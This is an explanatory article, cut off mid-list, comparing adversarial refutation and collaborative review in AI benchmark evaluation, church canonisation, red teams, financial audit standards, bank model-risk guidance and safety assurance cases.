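# Independent refuters and collaborative review in audit, assurance and AI evaluation

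## Refuting a claim and grading it

Independent refutation and collaborative review are two ways of checking a claim before people act on it. A claim here is a statement that can be true or false and that someone will rely on, such as "these accounts are fairly stated" or "this AI system is safe to release". In collaborative review, reviewers see each other's views and work towards one agreed verdict. A refuter is a person, team or AI system assigned to show that a claim is false or unsupported. Refuters usually work within an adversarial challenge, a planned attempt to refute a claim, with rules for what counts as success and who must answer. Financial auditors, bank supervisors, safety engineers and evaluators of AI systems use both approaches, and many reviews mix them.

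### The coding-benchmark example

A company announces that its new AI model solves 80% of a coding benchmark, a fixed set of programming problems that come with automatic tests. Suppose this one has 500 problems, each describing a fault in a real program. The model writes a repair, the tests run on it, and the problem counts as solved if they all pass. The company counts 400 solved problems and publishes a report. (All figures in this example are invented.)

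A grader judges how good the report is, and grading always ends in a score or an approval. She might check whether the report describes the set-up well enough for another team to repeat it and whether it gives a margin of error, then award it eight out of ten. That judgement is useful, but she can reach it without finding out whether the report's 80% figure is right, so a careful report of a wrong figure can score well.

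A collaborative panel of three discusses the same report. One member worries that the model saw the answers during training. Another explains how the company filters its training data, which satisfies the first. The panel agrees to accept the claim and ask for a longer description of the set-up. By combining knowledge that no single member had, the panel may have avoided a pointless investigation. But it may also have dropped a good objection, since nobody checked whether the filter worked.

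A refuter looks for reasons the figure could be wrong. An obvious one is that the model may have memorised some of the answers, since the programs and the repairs that human programmers once made to them are public. If the company will not open its training data, the refuter can give the model only the name of a problem and see whether it still produces the correct repair. Suppose it does so for 60 problems, all among the 400 it repaired. Without them, the score is 340 out of 440, or 77%.

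The tests may also be faulty. A test that checks too little will pass a repair that does not work. If the refuter writes stricter tests and 30 of the 400 repairs fail, the score on the full set drops to 370 out of 500, or 74%. Tests can also reject good repairs, which makes the company's figure too low, and an honest refuter reports that too.

The same model gives different answers on different attempts, so a company can raise its reported score by choosing which runs to publish. If it scored 72, 74, 75, 76 and 80% over five attempts, it could publish only the 80%, even though the average is about 75%. Auditors of real coding benchmarks look for the same sorts of fault.

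How much of a claim survives refutation depends on its exact wording. If the answers leaked, it is still true that "the model passed the tests on 400 of 500 problems", but that result is much weaker evidence that "the model can repair four faults in five", which is what a customer will probably take from the announcement. Before the work starts, someone has to write down which of these statements the refuter is attacking. Otherwise the company can retreat to the narrow one whenever the refuter casts doubt on the broad one.

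A refuter may also find no evidence against a claim. How strongly this supports the claim depends on what the search could have found. For instance, a refuter without the records of all five attempts can't discover that the company picked the best one, however hard they look.

### Task, contact and independence

The grader, the panel and the refuter differ in several respects, so when a review goes well, it is easy to credit the wrong difference. Anyone who sets up a review makes three choices: what to ask of the reviewers, whether to let them confer, and how independent of the claimant they must be.

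A reviewer's task is either to grade a claim or to refute it. A grader weighs strengths against weaknesses, so a good methods section can make up for a thin paragraph on training data. A refuter needs only one confirmed fault serious enough to defeat the claim, whatever its strengths.

Refuters and graders can either share findings as they work or work separately. Reviewers are independent when they judge without seeing each other's verdicts. Keeping them apart is meant to reduce the risk of correlated errors, which are mistakes that several reviewers share, so that their agreement adds little evidence. It does not remove that risk, because reviewers with the same training, or copies of one AI model, can make the same mistake without communicating.

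Independence also means freedom from the claimant's influence and interests, which is a matter of degree. In an engagement quality review, a qualified person outside the audit team checks the team's main judgements before the audit report goes out, but may still work for the same firm. Banking regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by independent experts who have the standing to force changes. Insiders tend to have better access. In the benchmark example, an employee can open run records that an outsider has to request, though the employee also has more to lose by publishing what they contain.

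The choices combine freely, as these ways of reviewing the benchmark report illustrate.

| Arrangement | Task | Contact between reviewers | Relation to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues discuss the draft report and approve it | Grade | In discussion | Inside |
| Two journal referees score the report on their own | Grade | Separate | Outside |
| A company team hunts together for leaked answers | Refute | In discussion | Inside |
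| Several outside laboratories each try to break the result | Refute | Separate | Outside |

If the outside laboratories find a fault that the colleagues missed, the comparison does not show why, because the laboratories had a different task, no contact with each other and no stake in the company. An experimenter would have to hold the other two conditions fixed to attribute the result to the task alone.

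### The default verdict

Refuters often end with a doubt that nobody can confirm or dismiss. Suppose the company refuses to share its training data and the test with problem names is inconclusive, so nobody can tell whether the answers leaked. The default verdict is the rule for what happens to the claim in that situation. The rule could let the claim stand until someone refutes it, or hold it back until the claimant has answered the doubt.

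The rule for handling unsettled doubts determines which mistakes the review will make. A false pass is a false claim that the review accepts, and a false rejection is a true claim that it rejects. Suppose a refuter examines 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. He proves 8 of the false claims wrong, raises doubts that remain unsettled about another 8 false claims and 16 true ones, and finds no fault with the other 4 false claims and 64 true ones. If unsettled doubts count in the claimant's favour, the review makes 12 false passes and no false rejections. If they count against the claimant, the same findings lead to 4 false passes and 16 false rejections.

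Defaults also change how people behave. If a claim stands until someone refutes it, a company benefits from keeping its records closed, because a doubt that nobody can confirm doesn't count against the claim. But if every open doubt blocks the claim, a refuter can delay a sound product by raising objections that are easy to make and hard to answer. Reviewers who choose the stricter default therefore need a rule for which doubts deserve an answer. Safety engineers record their doubts in writing and call them defeaters.

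Narrowing the claim sometimes avoids the choice. Both the company and the refuter could sign the statement "The model scored 80% on the public problems, and we could not rule out leaked answers." But it is less useful to a customer who wants to know how the model will do on new work.

### The devil's advocate

For centuries the Catholic Church judged proposed saints by a procedure with a strict default verdict and an official refuter. The refuter, a church lawyer called the promoter of the faith, argued against the candidates and was nicknamed the devil's advocate. The term now means anyone assigned to argue against a position, whatever they believe. Psychologists have run experiments comparing devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who actually hold the opposing view.

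Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, a thesis in canon law, traces the idea to the contradictorium, a procedure in which two opposing parties argued before an impartial judge. The Church was applying it to proposed saints by the 13th century. A permanent opponent came much later, and authors disagree on the date. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, found the first formal mention of such an officer under Pope Leo X, who reigned from 1513 to 1521. Fanning (1911), in *Promotor Fidei*, credited Clement XI with creating the office in 1708. Popular accounts also give 1587, but that date probably refers to the founding of the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled the cases. Burtsell's sentence about it is ambiguous, and John Paul II (1983), in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, dated the department's founding document to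 January 1588. The best-supported date for a standing office is 1631, when, according to Gray, Urban VIII appointed Antonio Cerri as the first permanent promoter. Burtsell says the same pope made the promoter's presence necessary for any act in a case to be valid.

The promoter had to write down every possible argument against the candidate, even those that seemed slight. He suggested natural explanations for reported miracles and selfish motives for apparently heroic deeds. As Fanning described the rule, a case could not proceed until the promoter's doubts were answered satisfactorily, so the burden lay on the petitioners, the people who wanted the new saint. Under the church's 1917 code of law, the promoter wrote objections to each of three dossiers on the merits of the case, and an advocate wrote the replies.

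John Paul II rewrote the procedure in 1983 because bishops had asked for something simpler, historical research had become more important, and the work required more knowledge than one lawyer could have. Under the new rules, the promoter of the faith chairs the meeting of theologians, votes in it and writes the report on it. Officials called relators now prepare the dossier, each with an outside collaborator. Gray points out that the law no longer explicitly requires the promoter to oppose the case, and he could not find anyone else who clearly has that duty. He would like the Church to assign it to a named party again. ACI Africa's *Meet the Modern-day "devil's advocate" in Canonization Process*, a news article, describes the promoter as still performing the devil's advocate's function. The 1983 law fits Gray's reading better, since a chairman who votes and reports for the group is closer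 to collaborative review than to refutation.

The old promoter was independent of the petitioners, but he worked for the Church, which had its own interest in having saints and in not honouring the wrong people. His accuracy is hard to judge because nobody has a separate list of true saints against which to count his false passes and false rejections. This history therefore shows how an institution can organise a refuter, but it provides no evidence about accuracy.

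### Red teams and murder boards

A red team plays the adversary. The term dates from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran Cold War simulations for the American military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, had a red team and a blue team argue over which contractor should get the contract for an experimental aircraft. The term later spread to computer security, where a red team tries to break into an organisation's networks or buildings with its permission, under written rules about what is off limits. More recently, people who attack AI models to find their weaknesses have also been called red teams.

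Some groups with a similar purpose argue instead of attempting break-ins. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which nearly took Israel by surprise despite ample warning signs, Israel set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra with a standing duty to present the contrary analysis. By the definitions above, its members are devil's advocates. A break-in has an advantage over an argument because everyone can agree on whether it succeeded, for example whether the team reached the server room. A failed break-in is harder to interpret, because a real intruder may have more time and no rules to follow.

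A murder board is a committee that attacks a proposal, or a person's answers, before they reach the real audience. Most accounts place its origin in the Pentagon. The phrase appeared in an American newspaper in 1916, in a report on the German police, but Transblawg's *Up before the murder board* (2005) calls it unlikely that the modern expression came from there. The physicist Hans Mark, who directed NASA's Ames Research Center from 1969 to 1977, set up a well-known murder board there. According to NASA's history of the centre, *Atmosphere of Freedom* (2014), it was a standing group of critics who questioned anyone with a new project or research area, to toughen them up for presentations at headquarters. Ames was shrinking and rumoured to face closure, and Mark wanted its people to hold positions they could defend against any attack. Politicians and judges use murder boards too. John Roberts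 had one to help him prepare for his confirmation as chief justice of the United States, according to a 2005 newspaper passage in A Way with Words' dictionary entry *murder board*.

The members of a murder board try to refute a claim, as a refuter does, but they work in discussion and on the claimant's side. The proposal comes out better defended, which may mean that the speaker has fixed its faults or only that the speaker has prepared smoother answers to awkward questions. A company that put its 80% claim through a murder board might publish all five runs, or it might just learn what to say when someone asks about them. Outsiders who hear that a claim has survived such a board need to know which of these happened.

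### Adversarial collaboration

Opponents can also design a test together. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people who help set their own goals become more committed to them and perform better, and their experiments had given different results. With Edwin Locke as a neutral third party, they jointly planned four new experiments, found what explained the difference, and published the work together in 1988. Daniel Kahneman, unaware of their work, developed a similar procedure about ten years later and may have been the first to call it adversarial collaboration.

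Each side keeps its own view and its motive to find fault with the other's, but the two design the test together, often with a moderator. They agree beforehand on what each side predicts and that the test is fair, so that the loser cannot easily dismiss the result.

For the benchmark claim, the company and the refuter might agree to write new problems after the model's training has ended, which rules out leaked answers. They would approve the tests, fix the number of runs, and count the average score instead of the best. They would also have to agree on what score refutes the claim. If a model solves 80% of such problems, its score on a random sample of *n* problems has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). With 100 problems that is 4 percentage points, so scores between 72% and 88% would be unsurprising, and a score of 75% would not settle whether the claim is true. With 1,600 problems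 the standard error falls to 1 point, and a score of 75% would be strong evidence against the claim.

Such agreements are not always possible. Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell argued in 2009 that adversarial collaboration is most feasible when it is least needed, among researchers who already respect each other and accept the same standards of evidence. It is least feasible where the camps dispute the methods and treat any concession as weakness. A company with a product to sell may not want a joint test, and a refuter who thinks the benchmark is worthless has little reason to help design a better one.

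## Independent review in financial audit and banking

In audit and banking, regulators have written standing rules on who may review, what the reviewer looks at and what happens if the reviewer objects, whereas the parties to an adversarial collaboration negotiate each check with their opponents. Under American audit rules, the reviewer's task is evaluation, a form of grading. American banking regulators ask for challenge, which is closer to refutation, but their newest guidance lets each bank decide how to organise it.

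### Who checks the auditors

A company's managers claim that its accounts are fairly stated. An audit firm tests that claim and publishes a report with its opinion. By publishing the report, the firm also claims that it has enough evidence to support the opinion. The engagement quality reviewer checks this second claim before the report goes out.

For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee audits, sets the rules for this check. It also inspects audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, must approve the PCAOB's standards.

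The PCAOB's standard on engagement quality review, *AS 1220*, applies to every audit under PCAOB rules, to reviews of interim accounts, and to some work on reports by brokers and dealers.

### AS 1220 step by step

The reviewer must be associated with a registered accounting firm. A reviewer from the firm that signs the report must be a partner or hold an equivalent post, but the firm may also use a reviewer from outside. Either must know enough about accounting and auditing to lead the audit under review.

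The reviewer must also be independent of the company being audited, but the standard does not require independence from the audit firm. A partner who reviews a colleague's work has a stake in the firm's income and reputation, and may have to work with that colleague for years.

Two further rules help keep the reviewer separate from the team. An engagement partner, the person in charge of an audit, may not review either of the company's next two audits, so a partner who led the 2023 audit could review the 2026 audit at the earliest. This rule applies only to engagement partners, and some small firms are exempt. The reviewer also may not make decisions for the team or take over any of its responsibilities, since they would later be reviewing their own work. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023), a staff report, describes a breach on two audits, where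 a reviewer had carried out some of the audit procedures and prepared working papers himself.

The reviewer talks to the team and reads its files, following the audit from start to finish. They start with planning, evaluating how the team assessed the company's business and risks and how it set materiality, the size above which an error would matter to investors. Next, the reviewer evaluates the significant risks, including fraud, and the team's response to each. They then evaluate how the team dealt with errors it found in the accounts and with weaknesses in the company's internal controls.

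The remaining items include the firm's independence from its client, any consultations on contentious points, and what the team told the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit). The reviewer reads the accounts and the audit report, and confirms with the engagement partner that no significant matter remains unresolved.

The standard uses the verb "evaluate" for nearly all of this work. One item goes slightly further by covering significant risks that the reviewer has identified as well as those on the team's list. If sales jumped in the last week of the year and the team did not flag it, the reviewer can ask why. But the standard does not direct the reviewer to search for such risks, and the reviewer works mostly from the team's own file. If the company had secretly promised customers that they could return the goods, a refuter might write to the customers to check, while a reviewer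 reading a well-organized file on those sales would probably find nothing wrong with it.

The review ends with a decision called concurring approval of issuance, and the firm may not let its client use the audit report without it. The reviewer may give this approval only if, after a careful review, he or she is not aware of a significant engagement deficiency. There are four kinds:

- the team did not obtain enough appropriate evidence;
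- the team reached the wrong overall conclusion;
- the audit report is not appropriate in the circumstances;
- the firm is not independent of its client.

Under the first kind, a reviewer can block a report because of a gap in the evidence, without showing that the accounts are wrong. On paper this is a strict default verdict, since the team has to settle the doubt before it can issue the report. The word "aware" weakens it, because a reviewer who has barely searched will be aware of few problems. The requirement to take due professional care is meant to prevent that, but someone has to judge afterwards whether the review was careful enough. The reviewer must therefore leave a record that an experienced outsider could follow, including the reasons for any refusal.

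### The amendments of 15 December 2026

Four paragraphs of AS 1220 change on 15 December 2026 as part of a package built around QC 1000, a new standard on how an audit firm controls the quality of all its work. The PCAOB (2025) postponed the package by a year.

The amended text of the PCAOB's *AS 1220* does not change the reviewer's job. In paragraphs 4 and 5, references to QC 1000 replace older wording on the reviewer's competence and objectivity. Paragraphs 10 and 15 use a new name for the process by which a firm decides whether to take on or keep a client. The two-audit bar, the ban on the reviewer making the team's decisions and the rule on approval stay the same.

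### The international standard

Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which published its own rules on engagement quality review, ISQM 2, in 2020. ISQM 2 also defines the review as an objective evaluation of the team's significant judgements and conclusions. A former engagement partner must wait at least two years before reviewing the same client's audit, and the current partner may not date the audit report until the reviewer confirms that the review is complete.

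The international rules cover fewer audits. A companion standard, ISQM 1, requires firms to arrange a review for audits of listed companies, for other engagements where the law requires one, and wherever the firm decides a review would help manage a risk to quality.

ISQM 2 comes slightly closer to requiring a challenge in two places. Where relevant, the reviewer must evaluate whether the team showed professional scepticism, the habit of questioning what the client says. A reviewer with concerns must also raise them with the engagement partner and, if the response is unsatisfactory, tell the firm that the review cannot be completed. A reviewer could still follow every step of either standard without attempting a refutation.

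### What inspectors found

In a 2023 report, PCAOB staff said they had criticised engagement quality review at 42% of the audit firms inspected in 2022, up from 37% in 2020. They called the trend troubling. The counts in the report's appendix match both percentages.

| Type of audit firm | Criticised in 2020 | Criticised in 2021 | Criticised in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US members of global networks | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
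| Foreign members of global networks | 2 of 27 | 1 of 36 | 10 of 51 |
| Other firms inspected every year | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 8 |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 27 of 103 | 35 of 81 | 34 of 80 |
| Other foreign firms | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Auditors of brokers and dealers | 42 of 65 | 20 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| All | 81 of 218 (37%) | 71 of 191 (37%) | 86 of 207 (42%) |

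The trend is weaker than it sounds. The overall rate did not change between 2020 and 2021, so the whole rise happened in one year. The staff highlighted a 33-percentage-point jump among the US members of global networks, but there are only six of these firms, and three drew criticism instead of one. Foreign members of the networks made up 9 of the 15 additional firms in 2022, partly because the PCAOB inspected more of them.

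The rates also cover different sets of firms, since inspectors visit many firms only every three years. Even if each year's firms were a random sample, chance could easily explain the 4.4-point difference between 2020 and 2022, which would have a standard error of about 4.7 points. The overall level is harder to dismiss, because inspectors criticised more than a third of the firms in each of the three years.

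The staff also sorted the criticisms made in 2021 and 2022 by type. In 82% of them, the reviewer had missed faults in the audit that PCAOB inspectors later found in areas with a significant risk of error or fraud. The other types were an unqualified or insufficiently objective reviewer, poor records, a missing approval, and no review at all. Each appeared in only 5 or 6% of cases, so in the typical case a reviewer had looked at the work and approved it.

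Regulators find it easier to punish a missing review than a weak one. The SEC is setting up a new enforcement group for audits. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that Ryan Wolfe, the enforcement division's chief accountant, expected the group to look for fundamental failures, such as an audit without an engagement quality reviewer, rather than second-guess auditors' judgements. The PCAOB has occasionally pursued weak reviews as well. In June 2023 it published a case against a reviewer who had approved several audit reports without carefully evaluating the teams' judgements, including their response to fraud risks.

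### Why a deficiency rate does not measure missed errors

Measuring how often reviewers miss faults requires knowing how many faulty audits reached them and how many of those they approved. Inspectors see only some of the faulty audits that reviewers approved. When a reviewer spots a problem and the team fixes it in time, the inspectors have no deficiency to report.

Two firms can have the same deficiency rate even when one firm's reviewers miss a much larger share of faults. In a hypothetical example, two firms each complete 100 audits. At the first, 20 audits reach the reviewers with a serious fault, and the reviewers catch 10. At the second, 50 audits reach the reviewers with a serious fault, and the reviewers catch 40. Both firms issue 10 faulty audits, so an inspector who checked every audit and made no mistakes would give both a deficiency rate of 10%, even though the first firm's reviewers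 missed half of the faulty audits and the second firm's missed a fifth.

Inspectors also miss faults. They usually find a fault in the audit first and then ask whether the reviewer should have caught it, so the count leaves out any fault that both miss. Inspectors' and reviewers' errors are likely to be correlated, because they have similar training and read much the same file.

Most of the deficiencies that matter here concern missing evidence, so a deficient audit can still have reached the right conclusion about the accounts. When it has, approving the audit is a false pass for the claim that the auditor had enough evidence, but not for the claim that the accounts are fairly stated.

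Two features of the inspections make the 42% even harder to interpret. First, the staff warn that the audits they select are not necessarily representative of a firm's work, and they examine only parts of each audit. Second, the 42% is a share of firms rather than reviews, and it includes any firm whose failures were pervasive enough to suggest a defect in its quality control. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), inspectors decide this by weighing how serious a finding is, how likely it is to recur, and the firm's history. Firms in the 42% may therefore differ greatly in how many bad reviews they had.

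Outsiders cannot check these decisions firm by firm, because the law allows the PCAOB to publish a criticism of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to address it within 12 months of the inspection report.

Deficiency rates can also change for reasons unrelated to reviewers. The four largest audit firms (the Big Four) had far fewer audits with serious deficiencies in the 2025 inspections than in 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates the probability that chance produced the overall improvement at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have audited better, the inspectors may have changed their methods, or the regulator may have become more lenient, but the rate alone does not show which explanation is right.

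Researchers can count misses directly only if they know where the faults are, which is why experiments with practising auditors sometimes plant them.

### The PCAOB's study of its own standard

In December 2018 the PCAOB published a review of how AS 1220 had worked since it came into force, its first such review of any standard. The staff used inspection and enforcement records, outside data and public comments. Their summary, *Engagement Quality Review* (PCAOB, 2018), reports that reviewers had become involved earlier in audits and that firms had reconsidered how they assigned reviewers. Reviewers also spent more time on their work, though the increase was very small compared with the total hours of an audit.

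The staff found some evidence that audits improved after the standard took effect, but said they had no causal evidence. Comparing audits before and after a standard cannot separate its effect from the effects of other changes in the same years. To separate them, the staff would have needed similar audits that the standard did not cover.

Earlier involvement may have drawbacks as well as benefits. A reviewer who sees the audit plan can point out a missing test while the team still has time to do it. But after months of helpful conversations in which the reviewer accepted the approach at each stage, they may find it harder to refuse approval. The study provides no way to weigh the two effects.

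### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for instance, how many borrowers will default or how much an investment portfolio could lose. The people who build a model claim that it is good enough for its purpose, and they want the bank to use it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued guidance on checking such claims, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance, known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 from April 2011.

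Both versions are built around effective challenge, which under SR 26-2 runs from a model's development through to its daily use. The guidance sets three conditions for the challengers:

- they have the expertise to criticise the model;
- they are independent enough to stay objective;
- they have the standing and influence in the bank to get changes made.

Each condition guards against a different failure. A challenger without expertise will not find the fault. A challenger whose promotion depends on the model's builder may find the fault but not report it. If a challenger without standing reports it, the bank may use the model anyway.

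This is closer to an instruction to refute than AS 1220 is, because the agencies want criticism and expect it to lead to changes. But SR 26-2 has no rules on what counts as a successful objection, and it does not give the challenger a formal veto like the audit reviewer's power to withhold approval. Much of the detailed work falls under validation, which the agencies describe as evaluating whether a model performs as expected.

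Model validation has three parts: checking whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense; comparing its estimates with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis; and continuing to monitor it in case customers or markets change. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner if it takes precautions, such as limiting how it uses the model.

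A bank's challengers have an advantage over audit reviewers because they can use outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 similar loans will default within a year. If defaults were independent of each other, the bank should expect 200, give or take about 14, and 300 would be very strong evidence against the model. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the builder can reply that it was a bad year and the model is sound. The challenger then has to show that the model should have allowed for bad years. It helps if the builder and challenger agreed beforehand on what result would count against the model, as in an adversarial collaboration.

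### What changed from SR 11-7

The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, also had three conditions, which it called incentives, competence and influence. The main difference is in the first. SR 11-7 said that challengers have stronger incentives when they are more separate from the model's developers, and when pay and company culture support them. It generally called for validation by people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers could still do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically.

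SR 26-2 keeps independence as a condition, but its validation section drops the general rule about who should do the work. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that validation quality depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". They still say that a bank should manage conflicts of interest between development and validation groups.

The new guidance is also explicitly non-binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

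SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. It still covers simpler forms of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that drafts the loan officer's assessment. For the language model, the agencies refer each bank to its own general risk management, and a bank may well decide to apply effective challenge anyway.

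### The argument over structural separation

Structural separation means putting challengers in a different part of the organisation from the people they challenge, under different managers, or outside the organisation. One argument for relaxing it is that someone who works near a model's builders learns how the model behaves and where its data came from, and may find faults that a distant department would miss. Another is that a small bank may not have enough specialists for two separate teams. A separate department is also little evidence of effective challenge by itself, because its staff may lack the skill to object or the influence to be heard.

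As adopted in 2024, the PCAOB's quality control standard, QC 1000, required firms that audit more than 100 listed companies to appoint at least one independent person to evaluate their judgements about their own quality control. The PCAOB (2026) dropped this requirement on 9 September 2026. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms, had supported the change, and some firms said they could not easily find qualified people.

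The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argued that an outside reviewer would have a motive to keep the audit firm happy, because the firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could remove them (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism over implementation burden*). He said the role would be a real safeguard only if someone independent of the firm controlled appointment, pay and removal, which would be difficult to arrange in private firms.

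Logothetis's argument is a good objection to outside reviewers who are independent in name only, but it is not a reason to prefer internal ones. An engagement quality reviewer who is a partner in the firm also depends on it for work and pay, so if that dependence makes an outsider's challenge unreliable, it should make the partner's unreliable too. The argument therefore supports stronger separation at least as well as it supports having none, unless the practical obstacles are too great.

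Supporters of separation worry most about financial incentives. Brown, then a member of the PCAOB's board, had argued earlier that a firm's commercial incentives can conflict with audit quality, and that independent oversight of its quality control could help. In 2026 Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors, writing for the PCAOB's investor advisory group, made a similar case for keeping the outside reviewer. He thought the PCAOB had overlooked private equity's growing investment in accounting firms and had overstated the costs. One of the board's benchmarks for those costs was the pay of directors at large companies, whose job is much broader than the reviewer's.

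The board had also considered a compromise that would keep the requirement only for the five firms that audit more than 500 listed companies. George Botic, a board member, voted for the amendments as a whole but was disappointed that this option failed. He doubted that the costs would be significant for such large firms, or that anyone could quantify the costs and benefits well enough to settle the matter.

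In banking, the best argument for keeping validators separate from model developers is that supervisors can check the separation. They can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of model development. To judge whether a validation was rigorous, they have to examine the work itself, which takes time and expertise. A bank under pressure to launch a product can more easily persuade itself that a friendly review was rigorous than that two teams with the same manager are separate. Under SR 26-2, the bank also no longer risks criticism merely for departing from the guidance.

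Defenders of SR 26-2 can answer that rigour is what protects the bank, and that if supervisors rely on organisation charts, banks will simply produce tidy ones. Supervisors could instead look at what challengers have achieved, such as how many models a bank changed or withdrew because of an objection. This record would be more informative at a bank where challengers regularly force changes than at one where they never do, since a lack of changes could mean either that the models are good or that the challengers are timid. A supervisor could find out which by secretly submitting a model with a known fault for review.

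Audit regulators may soon face the same difficulty. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved the changes to QC 1000 on 2 November, and that Logothetis plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems. In those files, inspectors found the faults that engagement quality reviewers had missed. If inspectors open fewer files, the PCAOB would depend more on each firm's account of its own controls, which the firm will not now have to appoint an outside reviewer to evaluate.

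## Objections and counter-arguments in assurance cases

The engineers who build a reactor's shutdown system usually know more about it than any regulator does, and they also write the argument that it is safe. An assurance case sets out such an argument in a fixed structure, with the evidence attached, so that other people can find its weak steps. When the argument is about safety, engineers often call it a safety case. In newer versions of the method, the authors also record objections to their own argument, called defeaters, and must settle each one before they rely on the conclusion.

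### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a tree with its main claim at the top. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives the example "The train is safe". Engineers split the main claim into narrower claims, and keep splitting until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence such as a test report. For each claim, a short written argument explains why the narrower claims or evidence below it are enough to establish it.

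Many steps in an assurance case need a side claim, an extra condition that makes the step work. Suppose engineers argue that a train is safe because its brakes, doors and signals are safe. The side claim is that nothing else on the train can cause serious harm. An objector can often make progress by asking what such a list leaves out.

Regulators often require an assurance case before certifying a system whose failure could kill people, but a bad one can make people overconfident. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) links several aviation incidents partly to faulty assurance cases, citing the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

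People who write assurance cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what they already believe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain that a developer who writes a safety case usually sets out to show that the system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. The developer of an AI model might, for example, unintentionally test its hacking skills on tasks that are unlikely to reveal them. Outside reviewers are a good defence against this bias, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) point out in *Assurance 2.0* that they typically arrive after the developer has built most of the case.

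### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, which may still be true. In the coding-benchmark example, leaked answers would undercut the claim that the model can repair four out of five faults, and a low score on new problems would rebut it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that safety engineers have always considered such objections, but often without recording them.

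Some authors, including Barrett and colleagues, add undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence itself. The objection that the engineers tested the train's brakes with a faulty speedometer is undermining. If the speedometer worked but they tested only on dry track, the objection that rails get wet is undercutting.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of undercutting from software testing. Engineers who run thousands of random tests need a test oracle, a way to decide whether each result is correct. Suppose they argue that the oracle is sound because it did well on the previous version of the system. A critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and they have changed slightly. The old results are no evidence of how the oracle handles the new requirements, because a sound oracle and an unsound one could both have produced those results.

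A formula from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim expresses this. If *c* is the claim and *e* is the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)],

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. If the oracle had a 90% chance of doing well on the old version whether or not it is sound for the new one, the weight is zero. If an unsound oracle had only a 10% chance of doing so, the weight is 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting in actual numbers. They want engineers to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

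The same question exposes a badly worded claim in their example. The engineers first write that the system "passed N tests", but almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. So they change the claim to say that the system passed N successive tests and had no failures at other times.

### The Assurance 2.0 procedure

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework makes the search for defeaters part of writing the assurance case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the detailed rules.

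Someone first attaches a doubt to any part of the case, even one as vague as a feeling that something is missing. The team then investigates and may dismiss the doubt as unwarranted or sharpen it into a specific counter-claim, such as that the brake tests did not cover icy track. It argues the matter in a subcase, a small assurance case attached to the defeater. The subcase ends in one of three ways.

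- **The team refutes the defeater.** It might find records of tests on icy track that the objector had not seen. The original case stands, and the team keeps the objection and the answer on file for later reviewers who have the same worry.
- **The team confirms the defeater and repairs the case.** It might run the missing tests, claim only that the train is safe above freezing, or redesign the brakes.
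- **The team confirms the defeater and accepts the flaw.** It records a residual risk and explains why the risk is small enough to live with.

Refuting a defeater often takes a second defeater aimed at the first. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this must not turn into a chain of bare denials. If one person says the brakes are unsafe and another just denies it, they have made no progress. The second defeater should attack a particular step in the subcase supporting the first, such as the assumption that the train will ever run on ice.

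### How one open defeater spreads

Software for Assurance 2.0 marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on other claims counts as true only if all of them, including any side claim, are true. Consider a chain of four claims:

1. The system is safe enough to use.
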